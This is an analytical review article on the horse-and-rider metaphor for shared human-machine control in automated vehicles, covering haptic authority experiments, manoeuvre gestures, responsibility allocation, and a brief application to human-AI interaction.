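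A device can also have good outer compatibility and poor inner compatibility. An experimental "haptic flight director" for aircraft turned the autopilot's commands into pushes on the pilot's stick. To let the autopilot fly, the pilot had to hold the stick in the centre against these pushes. With NASA's H-Mode stick, the pilot accepted the automation's command by letting the stick move. Pilots can easily feel the flight director's pushes, but Abbink and colleagues expect them to have trouble working out what the automation is doing and when to oppose it. They base this on how the device works and cite no test of it.

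Inner compatibility does not require a machine to think like a human, just as riding does not require a horse to. Flemisch and colleagues extend the term to emotions and values, which they say researchers have yet to explore. They also say designers should help the person understand the machine before having the machine build a model of the person. If the car and driver adapt to each other at the same time, each could become hard for the other to predict. This advice rests on argument, but it helps address the conflict between predictability and adaptation in the 2003 memorandum.

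### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In 2011 the DLR group turned to the question of who should answer for what a shared vehicle does. It distinguished four things:

- **Ability** is having the skill, time and equipment to do part of the driving.
- **Authority** is permission to do it, or to change who does it.
- **Control** is actually doing it.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to do it properly and to answer for the result.

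The main rule can be written as:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be held responsible for things they weren't allowed to influence, or given authority over things they can't handle. Whoever has more control should bear more responsibility. A machine can't be blamed the way a person can, so its share of the responsibility falls to the people and companies behind it.

HAVEit's designers broke the rule in one case. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the car could take control, but the driver could still override it. The driver therefore had authority without the ability to use it well. The designers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the car.

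### A driver who cannot catch the error

The rule is most useful when a driver is only watching an automated system but is still responsible for it. Suppose a car has been steering itself along a motorway for an hour without trouble. The software mistakes an old road marking for the edge of the lane, and the car starts to drift towards a barrier 1 metre away at half a metre per second. The car gives no warning, because the software has not detected anything wrong.

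The car will reach the barrier in 2 seconds. If the driver takes 1.2 seconds to notice the drift, 0.7 seconds to get their hands on the wheel and 0.6 seconds to correct the course, they need 2.5 seconds and are too late. (These times are illustrative.)

The driver has full authority, since they may take over whenever they like. But the car is steering, so they have no control, and they have almost no ability to prevent this particular crash. If the manufacturer's terms make them fully responsible, their responsibility matches their authority but far exceeds their ability. Adding an override button would not help, because the driver is already allowed to take over but doesn't have enough time to do so.

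One remedy is to increase the driver's ability. A driver in loose rein already has a hand on the control, which in this example saves 0.7 seconds and leaves 0.2 seconds to spare. Feeling the car move might also help the driver notice the drift sooner, although DLR did not examine this in its failure test.

Another remedy is to make the manufacturer responsible while the car is driving itself. Secured rein would suit this, since it works only on certified stretches of road. The manufacturer could also restrict the system to roads with wider margins. If the barrier were 2 metres away, the same driver would have 4 seconds, enough time to recover.

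A defender of the manufacturer's terms could reply that the driver should have stayed alert. This reply is stronger if the driver was watching a film, because they had the ability to prevent the crash and chose to give it up. It is weaker if they were trying to concentrate and their mind wandered after an uneventful hour, since Bainbridge's evidence suggests that this happens to most people. The rule doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't specify when to measure the driver's ability.

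People do not seem to apply the rule when they assign blame. In an online experiment, 250 people read about a crash in which a partially automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over. On a 100-point scale, they rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness than attentive ones, but blamed them about 10 points more. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had chosen to do something else. They also did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver was less able to respond.

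This suggests that a manufacturer could leave drivers with an unfair share of responsibility without much public objection. It does not refute the rule, which is about how designers and lawmakers ought to assign responsibility.

The group's later work places the balance within a larger scheme. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) calls for consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility, and for everyone involved to have a consistent understanding of the vehicle's levels of automation, modes and patterns of interaction. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connect the four concepts with accountability and with "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep enough influence over a system to answer for what it does.

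### From the steering wheel to the route

The framework behind H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire, described in *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*, already covered manoeuvres as well as moment-to-moment control. Both systems worked, which is some evidence that the framework is general. But both came from the framework, so they can't show that a car designed without it would do worse.

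In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (2019), Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues develop a proposal they first made in 2016. They treat shared control as cooperation on moment-to-moment control, and extend cooperation to manoeuvres and navigation. They compare shared control to the tip of a spear and cooperation on these higher layers to the shaft behind it.

They explain the layers with people moving a table. Two people who carry it together share control of it. A third person who tells them to wait while she opens a door is cooperating with them but does not share control, because she isn't touching the table. The three may also have agreed beforehand to take the table to a bus. A fourth layer covers communication about the cooperation itself. With some examples added, the layers look like this:

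| Layer | Moving the table | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Deciding to take it to the bus | Choosing a route |
| Manoeuvres | Waiting for someone to open the door | Deciding to overtake |
| Control | Carrying it | Steering and adjusting speed |
| Cooperation itself | Agreeing who gives directions | Changing from tight to loose rein |

On any layer, person and machine can share a task by working on it at the same time, or trade it by taking turns. H-Mode combines the two. Flemisch and colleagues put the driver's share of control at about 80% in tight rein and 20% in loose rein, so both sides are involved in either setting and trade part of the control when the rein changes. In secured rein, the automation has full control. These percentages describe the intended settings and are not measurements.

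The layers can conflict if a car cooperates on only one of them. Suppose a driver at 100 km/h starts to overtake a 200-metre line of lorries doing 80 km/h, with the driver's exit 800 metres ahead. Passing the lorries would take at least 36 seconds, during which the car would travel a kilometre. If the car cooperated only on steering, it would help the driver overtake, and the driver would miss the exit. A car that also took the route into account could suggest staying behind the lorries.

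Using the H-metaphor for navigation goes beyond the original, which left route planning to a separate system. Touch is also less suitable for this, because a pull on the stick can signal "stay right" but not that the exit is coming up. The car would need a display or speech as well.

The extended framework is based on argument. Flemisch and colleagues list typical attributes of cooperation, such as mutual predictability and a way to resolve conflicts, without defining it strictly. They borrow from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that a concept like "game" has no single defining feature. This lets them describe very different systems in the same terms, but it also makes the framework hard to test, because a system can lack one of the attributes and still count as cooperative.

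One of their claims would be easier to test. They say that when a supervising driver takes over, most of the delay comes from regaining awareness of the situation, and only part of it from moving the hands and feet. If so, having a hand on the wheel saves the driver of the drifting car only the smaller part of the delay, unless touch also keeps them aware. Flemisch and colleagues write that it does, citing two works by Abbink and others, but the earlier one, from 2011, presents this benefit as a hypothesis not yet proven.

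### Level of haptic authority

The level of haptic authority, a term from Abbink and Mulder's work at Delft, is how forcefully the automation acts through the control device. For a steering wheel, it is the stiffness of the virtual spring that holds the wheel at the angle the automation sets. Abbink and colleagues describe loose rein as a high level of haptic authority and tight rein as a low one.

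The automation spectrum covers the whole driving task, while haptic authority covers only the connection between hand and machine. Engineers can measure haptic authority in newton-metres per degree, but its effect depends on the device. A very stiff spring in a steering wheel turns the wheel into an autopilot, because the driver can no longer move it away from the angle the automation has chosen, whereas a very stiff accelerator pedal only stops the driver from pressing it.

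Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, used a design that separates haptic authority from three other choices:

- the path the automation follows, which should resemble one a human would choose
- the share of the steering effort that the motor supplies for that path
- how strongly the motor corrects the car when it strays from the path

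A statement such as "the automation has 80% of the control" is therefore ambiguous. When the driver and the automation are aiming for the same steering angle and the motor supplies 80% of the torque for a bend, the driver has to supply the other 20%, whatever the level of haptic authority. Haptic authority matters only when their target angles differ. If the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the automation's chosen angle, the spring resists with about 0.09 newton-metres at the lowest stiffness that Zwaan and colleagues used and 0.26 at the highest.

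A car can therefore do most of the steering and still be easy to overrule. In a design with a single spring, greater stiffness increases both the automation's share of the steering and the force needed to overrule it. Setting the two separately could give drivers the relief of loose rein with less resistance when they want to steer differently.

Designers often set haptic authority by trial and error. More of it generally keeps the car in its lane better, but drivers tend to prefer less because they have fewer forces to fight. Zwaan and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by making the wheel stiffer only when the car was close to leaving its lane. Within 2 seconds of crossing the line, the stiffness followed this formula, where t is the time left in seconds:

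stiffness = 0.0085 + 0.017 × (1 + cos((t + 2) × π/4))

Two seconds from the line, the steering stiffness is 0.0085 newton-metres per degree, the simulated car's normal value. It rises to about 0.0135 at 1 second and 0.0255 at the line, so most of the increase comes in the last second. One version stiffened the wheel in both directions, while the other stiffened it only towards the nearby edge, leaving the driver free to steer back to safety.

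Fourteen people drove at 86 km/h on a simulated road whose lanes alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. They tried both adaptive versions, constant low stiffness, constant high stiffness, and manual driving. In the narrow lanes, drivers and the motor opposed each other significantly less with the adaptive versions than with constant high stiffness. Safety margins did not differ significantly between the four assisted settings.

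Zwaan and colleagues conclude that adaptive stiffness seems to reduce conflict while keeping the safety benefit of high stiffness. The experiment supports the claim about conflict better than the claim about safety, because high stiffness did not produce significantly better safety margins than low stiffness. With 14 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Haptic authority can be negative. When an obstacle appeared ahead, another Delft design reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that led straight into it, sometimes below zero. With a stiffness of −0.1 newton-metres per degree, a driver who turns the wheel 2 degrees left of that angle feels a push of 0.2 newton-metres further left. The driver chooses the side, and the motor speeds up the swerve. Abbink and colleagues reported that drivers in a simulator crashed less often with this help than without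 it, and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

With these experiments, haptic authority has more direct support than the other principles. But Abbink and colleagues noted in 2011 that most studies of haptic shared control compared it with manual driving. A comparison with ordinary automation would better test H-Mode's central claim, that sharing control keeps people more involved than handing it over. Abbink and colleagues also found little research on long-term effects such as overreliance and loss of skill.

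In Zwaan and colleagues' design, the car changes its authority automatically, whereas in H-Mode the driver usually controls when it changes. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues tested a way for operators to change the authority with their grip, as NASA had suggested in 2003. Eight people used a system that varied the strength of its guidance with how hard they gripped the control. Smisek and colleagues suggest the system could serve as an intuitive manual override if the guidance malfunctions.

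## Steering gestures, wider uses and the limits of the comparison, 2017 to 2026

H-Mode's secured rein let drivers take their hands off the control but not choose manoeuvres. The German project Vorreiter aimed to give them that choice without making them steer. The driver would briefly push or stroke the steering wheel, and the car would carry out the manoeuvre. Vorreiter means "pioneer" or, literally, a rider who goes in front.

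*Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) dates the project's start to 2016. The partners were RWTH Aachen University, the Fraunhofer institute IAO, the University of Stuttgart, the Berlin School of Economics and Law and the car supplier Valeo. They wanted gestures that would suit all drivers, including novices, older people and people with disabilities, according to *Intuitive Partially and Highly Automated Driving* (2019), Fraunhofer IAO's programme for a symposium on the results.

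### Ordering a manoeuvre by hand

Each gesture is a small part of the movement the driver wants from the car. The driver pushes left to ask the car to go left, and forwards to ask it to start or speed up. The team developed a push and twist set, in which the driver applies force to the wheel or another device, and a swipe set, in which the driver only strokes the surface.

Herzberger, Wasser and Flemisch (2022), in *Control Centers for Maneuver-Based Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, list the project's eleven basic manoeuvres: start, speed up, slow down, stop, brake in an emergency, change lane to the left or right, turn left or right, make a U-turn and overtake. Gestures can point forwards, backwards, left or right, so one gesture may have to stand for several manoeuvres. A push to the left could mean a lane change on a motorway and a turn at a junction. The software uses the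 traffic situation to choose between them, as follows:

1. The car continuously checks which manoeuvres are possible and shows them to the driver, for example as paths on a head-up display.
2. The driver makes a gesture.
3. The software matches the gesture to a manoeuvre and checks whether it is safe and legal at the current level of automation.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre or refuses it.

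The driver can cancel by breaking off the gesture or, once the manoeuvre has begun, by gesturing in the opposite direction. A gesture is therefore more like a request than a command. Showing the options first also reduces the risk of a misunderstanding, if the driver looks at the display. When a side road lies just beyond a slow lorry, a push to the left could mean either "overtake" or "turn", so the driver needs to see which one the car has selected.

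### Telling a gesture from ordinary steering

In Vorreiter's system, turning the wheel did not steer the car at SAE levels 3 and 4, so the software could treat the movement as a gesture. At level 2, the driver had to keep at least one hand on the wheel and turning it still steered the car, so the same movement could be either a small steering correction or a request to change lanes.

The software triggered the manoeuvre only when a twist exceeded a threshold, and a weaker twist just steered the car. Some drivers twisted too gently and drifted slowly into the next lane by hand, without triggering the automatic lane change. For example, a car moving sideways at 0.3 metres per second takes about six seconds to cover 1.75 metres, about half the width of a lane. During that time, the driver could easily believe that the automation was changing lanes.

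A lower threshold would catch more gentle gestures but would also mistake more corrections for gestures. Even a low error rate matters because ordinary steering is much more common than gesturing. If a driver makes 600 small corrections and 10 gestures in an hour, and the software misreads 1% of the corrections, it will register 6 unwanted requests alongside the 10 real ones.

To detect swipes, Valeo built a steering wheel with touch sensors in separate zones, and the Aachen group wrote software to recognise the pattern of a swipe across them. A row of lights on the wheel gave the driver feedback. At level 2, the software sometimes registered a one-handed swipe as a two-handed gesture because the driver's other hand was holding the wheel. *SWIP-IT*, another swipe concept based on the horse metaphor, was designed for level 4, where nobody needs to hold the wheel, so this error should be rarer.

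### Twenty-six drivers try the gestures

Herzberger and colleagues tested both sets in a stationary simulator. The 26 participants were aged 19 to 64, averaging 29, and about three quarters were men. Each session lasted around four hours, including explanations and questionnaires, and took participants along country roads and a motorway, through roadworks and into a car park. They drove with push and twist gestures and with swipes, each at level 2 and at levels 3/4, and also drove manually. They tried each system once before anyone explained it and again afterwards.

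The researchers sorted every attempted gesture into one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | The car recognised the gesture and carried out the manoeuvre | It moves into a free lane |
| True negative | The car recognised the gesture but rightly refused | A van is in the next lane |
| False positive | The car acted on an unintended gesture or chose the wrong manoeuvre | It speeds up when the driver shifts a hand |
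| False negative | The car missed the gesture or refused a manoeuvre that was possible | It stays behind a lorry although the next lane is free |

Most outcomes were true positives or true negatives. The main exception was forward and backward swipes at level 2, which produced a relatively high rate of false positives. Many participants struggled to use the same wheel for both steering and gestures.

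Herzberger and colleagues consider false negatives safer than false positives. This is true of a missed lane change, which delays the driver slightly. But the project's manoeuvres also include emergency braking, and a car that fails to detect that request could crash.

Drivers eventually solved more than 75% of the situations correctly in every condition. This figure includes repeated attempts, so it is a poor measure of how often a gesture worked the first time. It is also modest for everyday use. At a success rate of 80%, a driver who orders ten manoeuvres on the way to work would not get about two of them.

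Participants preferred pushing and twisting to swiping at both levels of automation. At levels 3/4 they also preferred pushing and twisting to manual driving, but at level 2 they preferred manual driving to either set of gestures. The comparison between gesture sets is fair, because the automation did the same work in both. The comparison with manual driving is less informative, since participants may have liked being driven rather than the gestures themselves. To find out whether gestures are a good way to command manoeuvres, the study would also have needed to test a highly automated car with ordinary buttons.

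The simulator wheel gave no feedback about the road surface. In a real car, ruts and slopes also pull on the wheel, which could make gentle twists harder to recognise. For tests in traffic, the project built a car in which a human driver, hidden behind a half-mirror, acts as the automation. With the glass open, the car becomes a theatre system in which the participant and the hidden driver can discuss the design. The partners showed the car at their 2019 symposium, but in 2022 Herzberger and colleagues still described a study in real traffic as a next step. Such a study could test whether people use the gestures sensibly on the road, but not whether software would drive as well as the hidden driver.

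### What gestures keep from the horse

Vorreiter develops the short cues that riders use to start or stop a longer sequence, such as a change of gait. It also keeps the horse's ability to refuse and gives the driver a signal that resembles the movement they want.

At levels 3 and 4, however, the driver does not have to touch the wheel between gestures. A driver who lets go cannot feel the car's plan through the wheel, as a rider could feel a horse's through the reins, and has to see it on a display. The car also loses a continuous source of evidence about whether the driver is paying attention. In this respect Vorreiter is close to Conduct-by-Wire, although its gestures are easier to connect with the car's movement than menu entries are.

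Swiping departs further from the H-metaphor than pushing does, because a driver who pushes or twists a motorised control can feel resistance, while one who strokes a surface relies mostly on the lights for feedback. The participants' preference for pushing and twisting fits the metaphor's emphasis on force, though they may also have preferred these gestures because the software recognised them more reliably.

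Other designers have removed the need to touch the controls. *User-Defined Voice and Mid-Air Gesture Commands for Maneuver-based Interventions in Automated Vehicles* proposes spoken commands, with mid-air hand gestures for when passengers are talking. Drivers can then sit away from the controls, but they cannot feel the car push back when they give a command.

*Control Centers for Maneuver-Based Teleoperation* extends the choice of manoeuvre to a remote operator. A car that meets a stationary lorry might propose crossing a solid line to pass it, and the operator would approve or reject the proposal. If the operator steered the car remotely, a connection delay of 0.3 seconds would mean that a car at 50 km/h travelled about 4 metres before a steering correction took effect. The same delay hardly matters if the car waits for permission and then drives itself. The concept had not yet led to a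 prototype control centre. The operator and car divide the work as a rider and horse do, but the operator, unlike a rider, will not be hurt in a crash.

### Shared steering outside the H-Mode group

The Japanese steering supplier JTEKT has used the comparison for a product it calls Pairdriver. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes its aim as reproducing "the rider and the horse" on mass-produced steering hardware. In many existing systems, a driver who steers against the automation switches it off. Pairdriver lets the driver take over without fully deactivating the automation.

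The software has three functions. The first lets the driver and the automation steer at the same time. The second sets how strongly the automation responds, depending on whether the two are meant to cooperate or compete. The third works out the driver's intention from their steering and changes the car's planned path to match. A driver who keeps moving away from a lorry should have to push less as the path adapts.

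JTEKT reports that several drivers tried the system in a real vehicle and could steer smoothly with less effort. The test moved the idea beyond the simulator, but the project assumed that another system had already chosen the type of interaction to suit the traffic and the driver. That choice is the hardest part of arbitration. Less effort also doesn't show that drivers stay more attentive, which is the purpose of keeping them involved.

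JTEKT, a supplier that has taken up the horse comparison, presents Pairdriver as technology under development and does not name a production car that uses it. Herzberger and colleagues mention a Honda concept car with a similar way of steering, but they do not connect its design to the horse.

*Distributed cognition for collaboration between human drivers and self-driving cars* (Plebe, Rosati Papini and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator version, built at the University of Trento, in which the driver uses the wheel and pedals to give hints to an automated driver. A hint can lead the car to change lanes or overtake when this is safe, but the software can ignore hints that are dangerous or too slight to matter. The demonstration shows that such an exchange can work. It also shows how far the driver's role can shrink, because the software determines how much influence a hint has, whereas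 a rider can insist by pulling harder.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Flemisch's group has turned to what happens when people move between vehicles with different automation. *From Human Systems Integration to Human Systems Migration* (Flemisch, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans of MiRoVA, a German research project, and distinguishes three kinds of move. A driver who moves up to more automation may trust it too much. One who moves down to less may miss a function they relied on, such as automatic braking. One who moves sideways, to a car with the same level of automation, may find that it behaves differently. For example, a driver used to radar-based cruise control may not expect a camera-based system to have trouble in heavy rain.

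A rider expects to spend time getting to know a new horse, whereas someone who collects a hire car usually drives straight off. The comparison is useful because it suggests that two cars with the same functions can still need different handling. MiRoVA had only just started, so its paper offers a way to organise these risks but no measurements of them.

Flemisch and colleagues also trace the SAE levels partly to the horse and rider, through the German working group that published definitions in 2012. As a member of that group, Flemisch is well placed to know about the influence but also has an interest in claiming it. The levels kept the idea of a range between manual and automated driving, but not the shared physical control that the reins represent.

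*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) compares manual steering, haptic shared control and traded control, in which driver and automation take turns, in a simulator. After each automated drive, participants rate from 1 to 10 whether they had sufficient control, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the car. As of 2011, most studies of haptic shared control had not compared it with automation. The experiment also records behaviour, which matters because drivers in DLR's emergency tests felt more in control before they learned that the car had briefly disconnected them than they did afterwards.

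### Exoskeletons and other physically coupled machines

Inga and colleagues place H-Mode within a wider class of machines that share physical work with people. These include exoskeletons, which support or strengthen the wearer's movements, and industrial workbenches where a person and a robot handle the same part. An exoskeleton resembles a ridden horse more closely than a car does, because its wearer feels it through much of the body and cannot briefly put it down.

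The 2021 paper describes four stages of working with machines. In coexistence, person and machine share a space but have separate tasks. In cooperation, the machine helps with a common goal, like a drill that displays the angle and depth of the hole. Collaboration adds physical contact and roles that can change during the task. The highest stage is "symbiosis", which Inga and colleagues assess on four dimensions:

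- **Task:** person and machine share both the decisions and the actions.
- **Interaction:** each has a working model of the other's intentions.
- **Performance:** together they do better than the sum of their separate abilities.
- **Experience:** the person finds the system acceptable, can become absorbed in the task, and feels that the actions and even the machine are part of themselves.

A scale of control shares would give the same value to two exoskeletons that each supplied half the force for lifting a box, even if one moved in time with its wearer and the other pulled against them. The two would still differ on the other three dimensions.

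Inga and colleagues support the framework with earlier research, including studies in which flexible changes of role affected performance, but they do not test it as a whole in an experiment. Their definition also makes it difficult to test whether symbiotic systems perform better and whether people like using them, because a system must meet both conditions to count as symbiotic. An experiment would have to define symbiosis by the first two dimensions and then measure whether the other two improve.

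They also want a more equal relationship than the one between rider and horse, with neither partner permanently in charge of the task, although they would let the person switch the machine off completely.

### Lessons for AI from horse riding

In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) apply the comparison to AI in general, including chatbots and software that helps doctors read medical images. They object to judging AI by how well it imitates people, as the Turing test does. Horses are useful partners because their abilities differ from ours. Horses see clearly along the horizon and react quickly to danger, while riders can plan ahead. Jarrahi and Ahalt want AI to process large amounts of data while people supply context and judgement.

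Jarrahi and Ahalt therefore recommend that developers "tame" a system by reducing its potential to do harm before people rely on it, then accustom it to the place where it will work. They say the system should be predictable, because riders come to trust a horse by learning what it will do. They consider general-purpose chatbots too inconsistent and suggest more specialised models where the stakes are high. They also recommend that person and machine learn from each other's responses, and that people keep the final responsibility.

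The essay argues by analogy and reports no experiment. The merits of its medical example, in which software highlights suspicious areas for a radiologist, do not depend on the comparison with horse riding. The analogy can suggest questions to ask about a system, such as what signs appear before it makes a mistake.

Some of Jarrahi and Ahalt's advice also conflicts. They want AI to behave consistently and to keep adapting to its users, a tension also present in the 2003 memorandum. They also recommend letting AI learn from its own decisions, as horses learn by trial and error. A trainer can let a horse learn this way in an enclosed field, where a mistake does little harm. A hospital would need a similarly safe place to test a diagnostic system.

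The division of labour may not last either. A horse will never learn to plan a route on a map, but developers keep extending what AI can do, so roles based on the strengths of one generation of software may make little sense for the next.

### Few drivers have ridden a horse

The H-metaphor is meant to explain an unfamiliar machine through something familiar, but most drivers have little direct experience with horses. Flemisch and colleagues answered this objection in 2003 by arguing that people in almost any culture understand the idea of a horse, and DLR's small study of expectations gives this some support.

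The metaphor can also help designers even if drivers never hear about it. A driver can push left to go left without knowing that the idea came from riding, so a lack of riding experience matters less. But the metaphor then becomes a source of ideas for engineers, who must show that each idea works for people who know nothing about horses.

Plebe and colleagues list other comparisons that designers have used. One is a flying instructor who helps a student by moving the controls, or shows approval or disapproval by gripping them more or less firmly. Another is two people carrying an object together. Far more drivers have done this than have ridden a horse. JTEKT uses both the horse and rider and two people carrying a desk to explain how its software negotiates through force.

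These alternatives imply different relationships between driver and machine, and the choice of metaphor depends on which one the designer wants the driver to expect. An instructor knows more than the student and can overrule them, which may suit an emergency system but could lead drivers to trust the machine too much in ordinary driving. Two people carrying a desk are roughly equals. The horse makes it clearer that the machine has useful but limited intelligence and that the person is in charge.

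### Riding takes long training

Riding well takes years to learn, whereas car makers want customers to be able to drive a new model straight away. The 2003 paper acknowledged this problem and said engineers could leave out the more obscure cues. Vorreiter followed this approach by using only a few directions and involving novice and disabled drivers in its workshops. Participants still confused gestures with steering at level 2, so a simple set of signals was not enough by itself.

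Some training may be unavoidable. RWTH Aachen University's *From automation to collaboration* (May 2026) announced AutHUMate, a European project whose full name includes "Adaptive User Training". Lessons that adapt to the driver would be less of a burden than years in a riding school. But they would need to cover the car's limits as well as its controls, since a driver can master a gesture in minutes and still not know when the sensors fail.

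### Horses bolt, and software has no fear

Jarrahi and Ahalt point out that even a trusted horse can shy or gallop off. The usual reply is that the metaphor refers to a well-trained horse and that engineers don't have to copy a horse's bad habits when they design a car. For instance, they can limit how sharply the car may swerve, which no trainer can do with a frightened horse.

A nervous horse often shows its rider that something is wrong through its ears, breathing or body tension, but software that misclassifies a lorry as open sky may carry on as smoothly as before. NASA's designs included an "I am unsure" signal for the stick, which helps when the software can detect its own uncertainty but can't warn the driver about an error the software doesn't detect.

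A horse also has its own reasons to avoid danger. In IO+'s *The horse teaches its successor to drive itself*, columnist Carlo van de Weijer writes that a horse will never run into a tree or over a cliff, even if its rider tries to make it. A car avoids a tree only because engineers gave it sensors that can detect trees and software that treats them as obstacles.

Engineers can reply that a car needs to behave safely but doesn't need to feel fear. NASA's aircraft software gave safety priority over the pilot's request, though it had no feelings. Programmed priorities can even be better than an animal's instincts. A horse may pass safely under a branch that knocks its rider to the ground, whereas a car can be programmed to take account of its passengers and the people outside it.

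This answers the objection for dangers that the engineers anticipated. An animal also fears many things that nobody taught it to avoid, though some of them, such as plastic bags, are harmless. A driver who thinks of the car as a horse may therefore expect it to have a general instinct for self-preservation, which it lacks. Designers could reduce this risk by telling drivers which hazards the car cannot detect, but drivers would then have to remember a list, which the metaphor was meant to make unnecessary.

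### The rider remains answerable

Van de Weijer also recalls his grandfather, who slept on a cart while the horse followed a familiar route to the cows. The horse could manage that route alone, but this never led to carriages without a coachman. Van de Weijer argues that a rider whose horse runs into a china shop cannot blame the farm that bred it, and that for decades drivers will likewise be unable to leave responsibility to the car.

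He bases this partly on the Vienna Convention's rule that drivers must always be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals. "Guide" seems to allow for an animal that does some of the work itself, while "control" suggests a machine that does nothing without its driver. "Guide" would therefore suit a horse-like car better, although the rule uses "control" for vehicles.

Article 34 bis of the Convention, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical and national rules. The old sentence about vehicles and animals therefore no longer settles whether a car may drive itself. The Convention sets traffic rules and leaves liability for damage to national law.

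The comparison with a rider is weakest on this question of blame. Unlike a breeder, who cannot alter a horse after selling it, a manufacturer can change how thousands of cars behave with a software update. The driver cannot inspect the software and may not know it has changed, whereas a rider may have spent years getting to know one horse. If responsibility should depend on control and ability, as Flemisch's group argued, some of it has to move from the driver to the manufacturer.

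Jarrahi and Ahalt's version of the argument allows for this, because they place responsibility on humans in general, including people who do not use the system directly. A developer or manufacturer could therefore be answerable for a car's mistake even if the driver was not.
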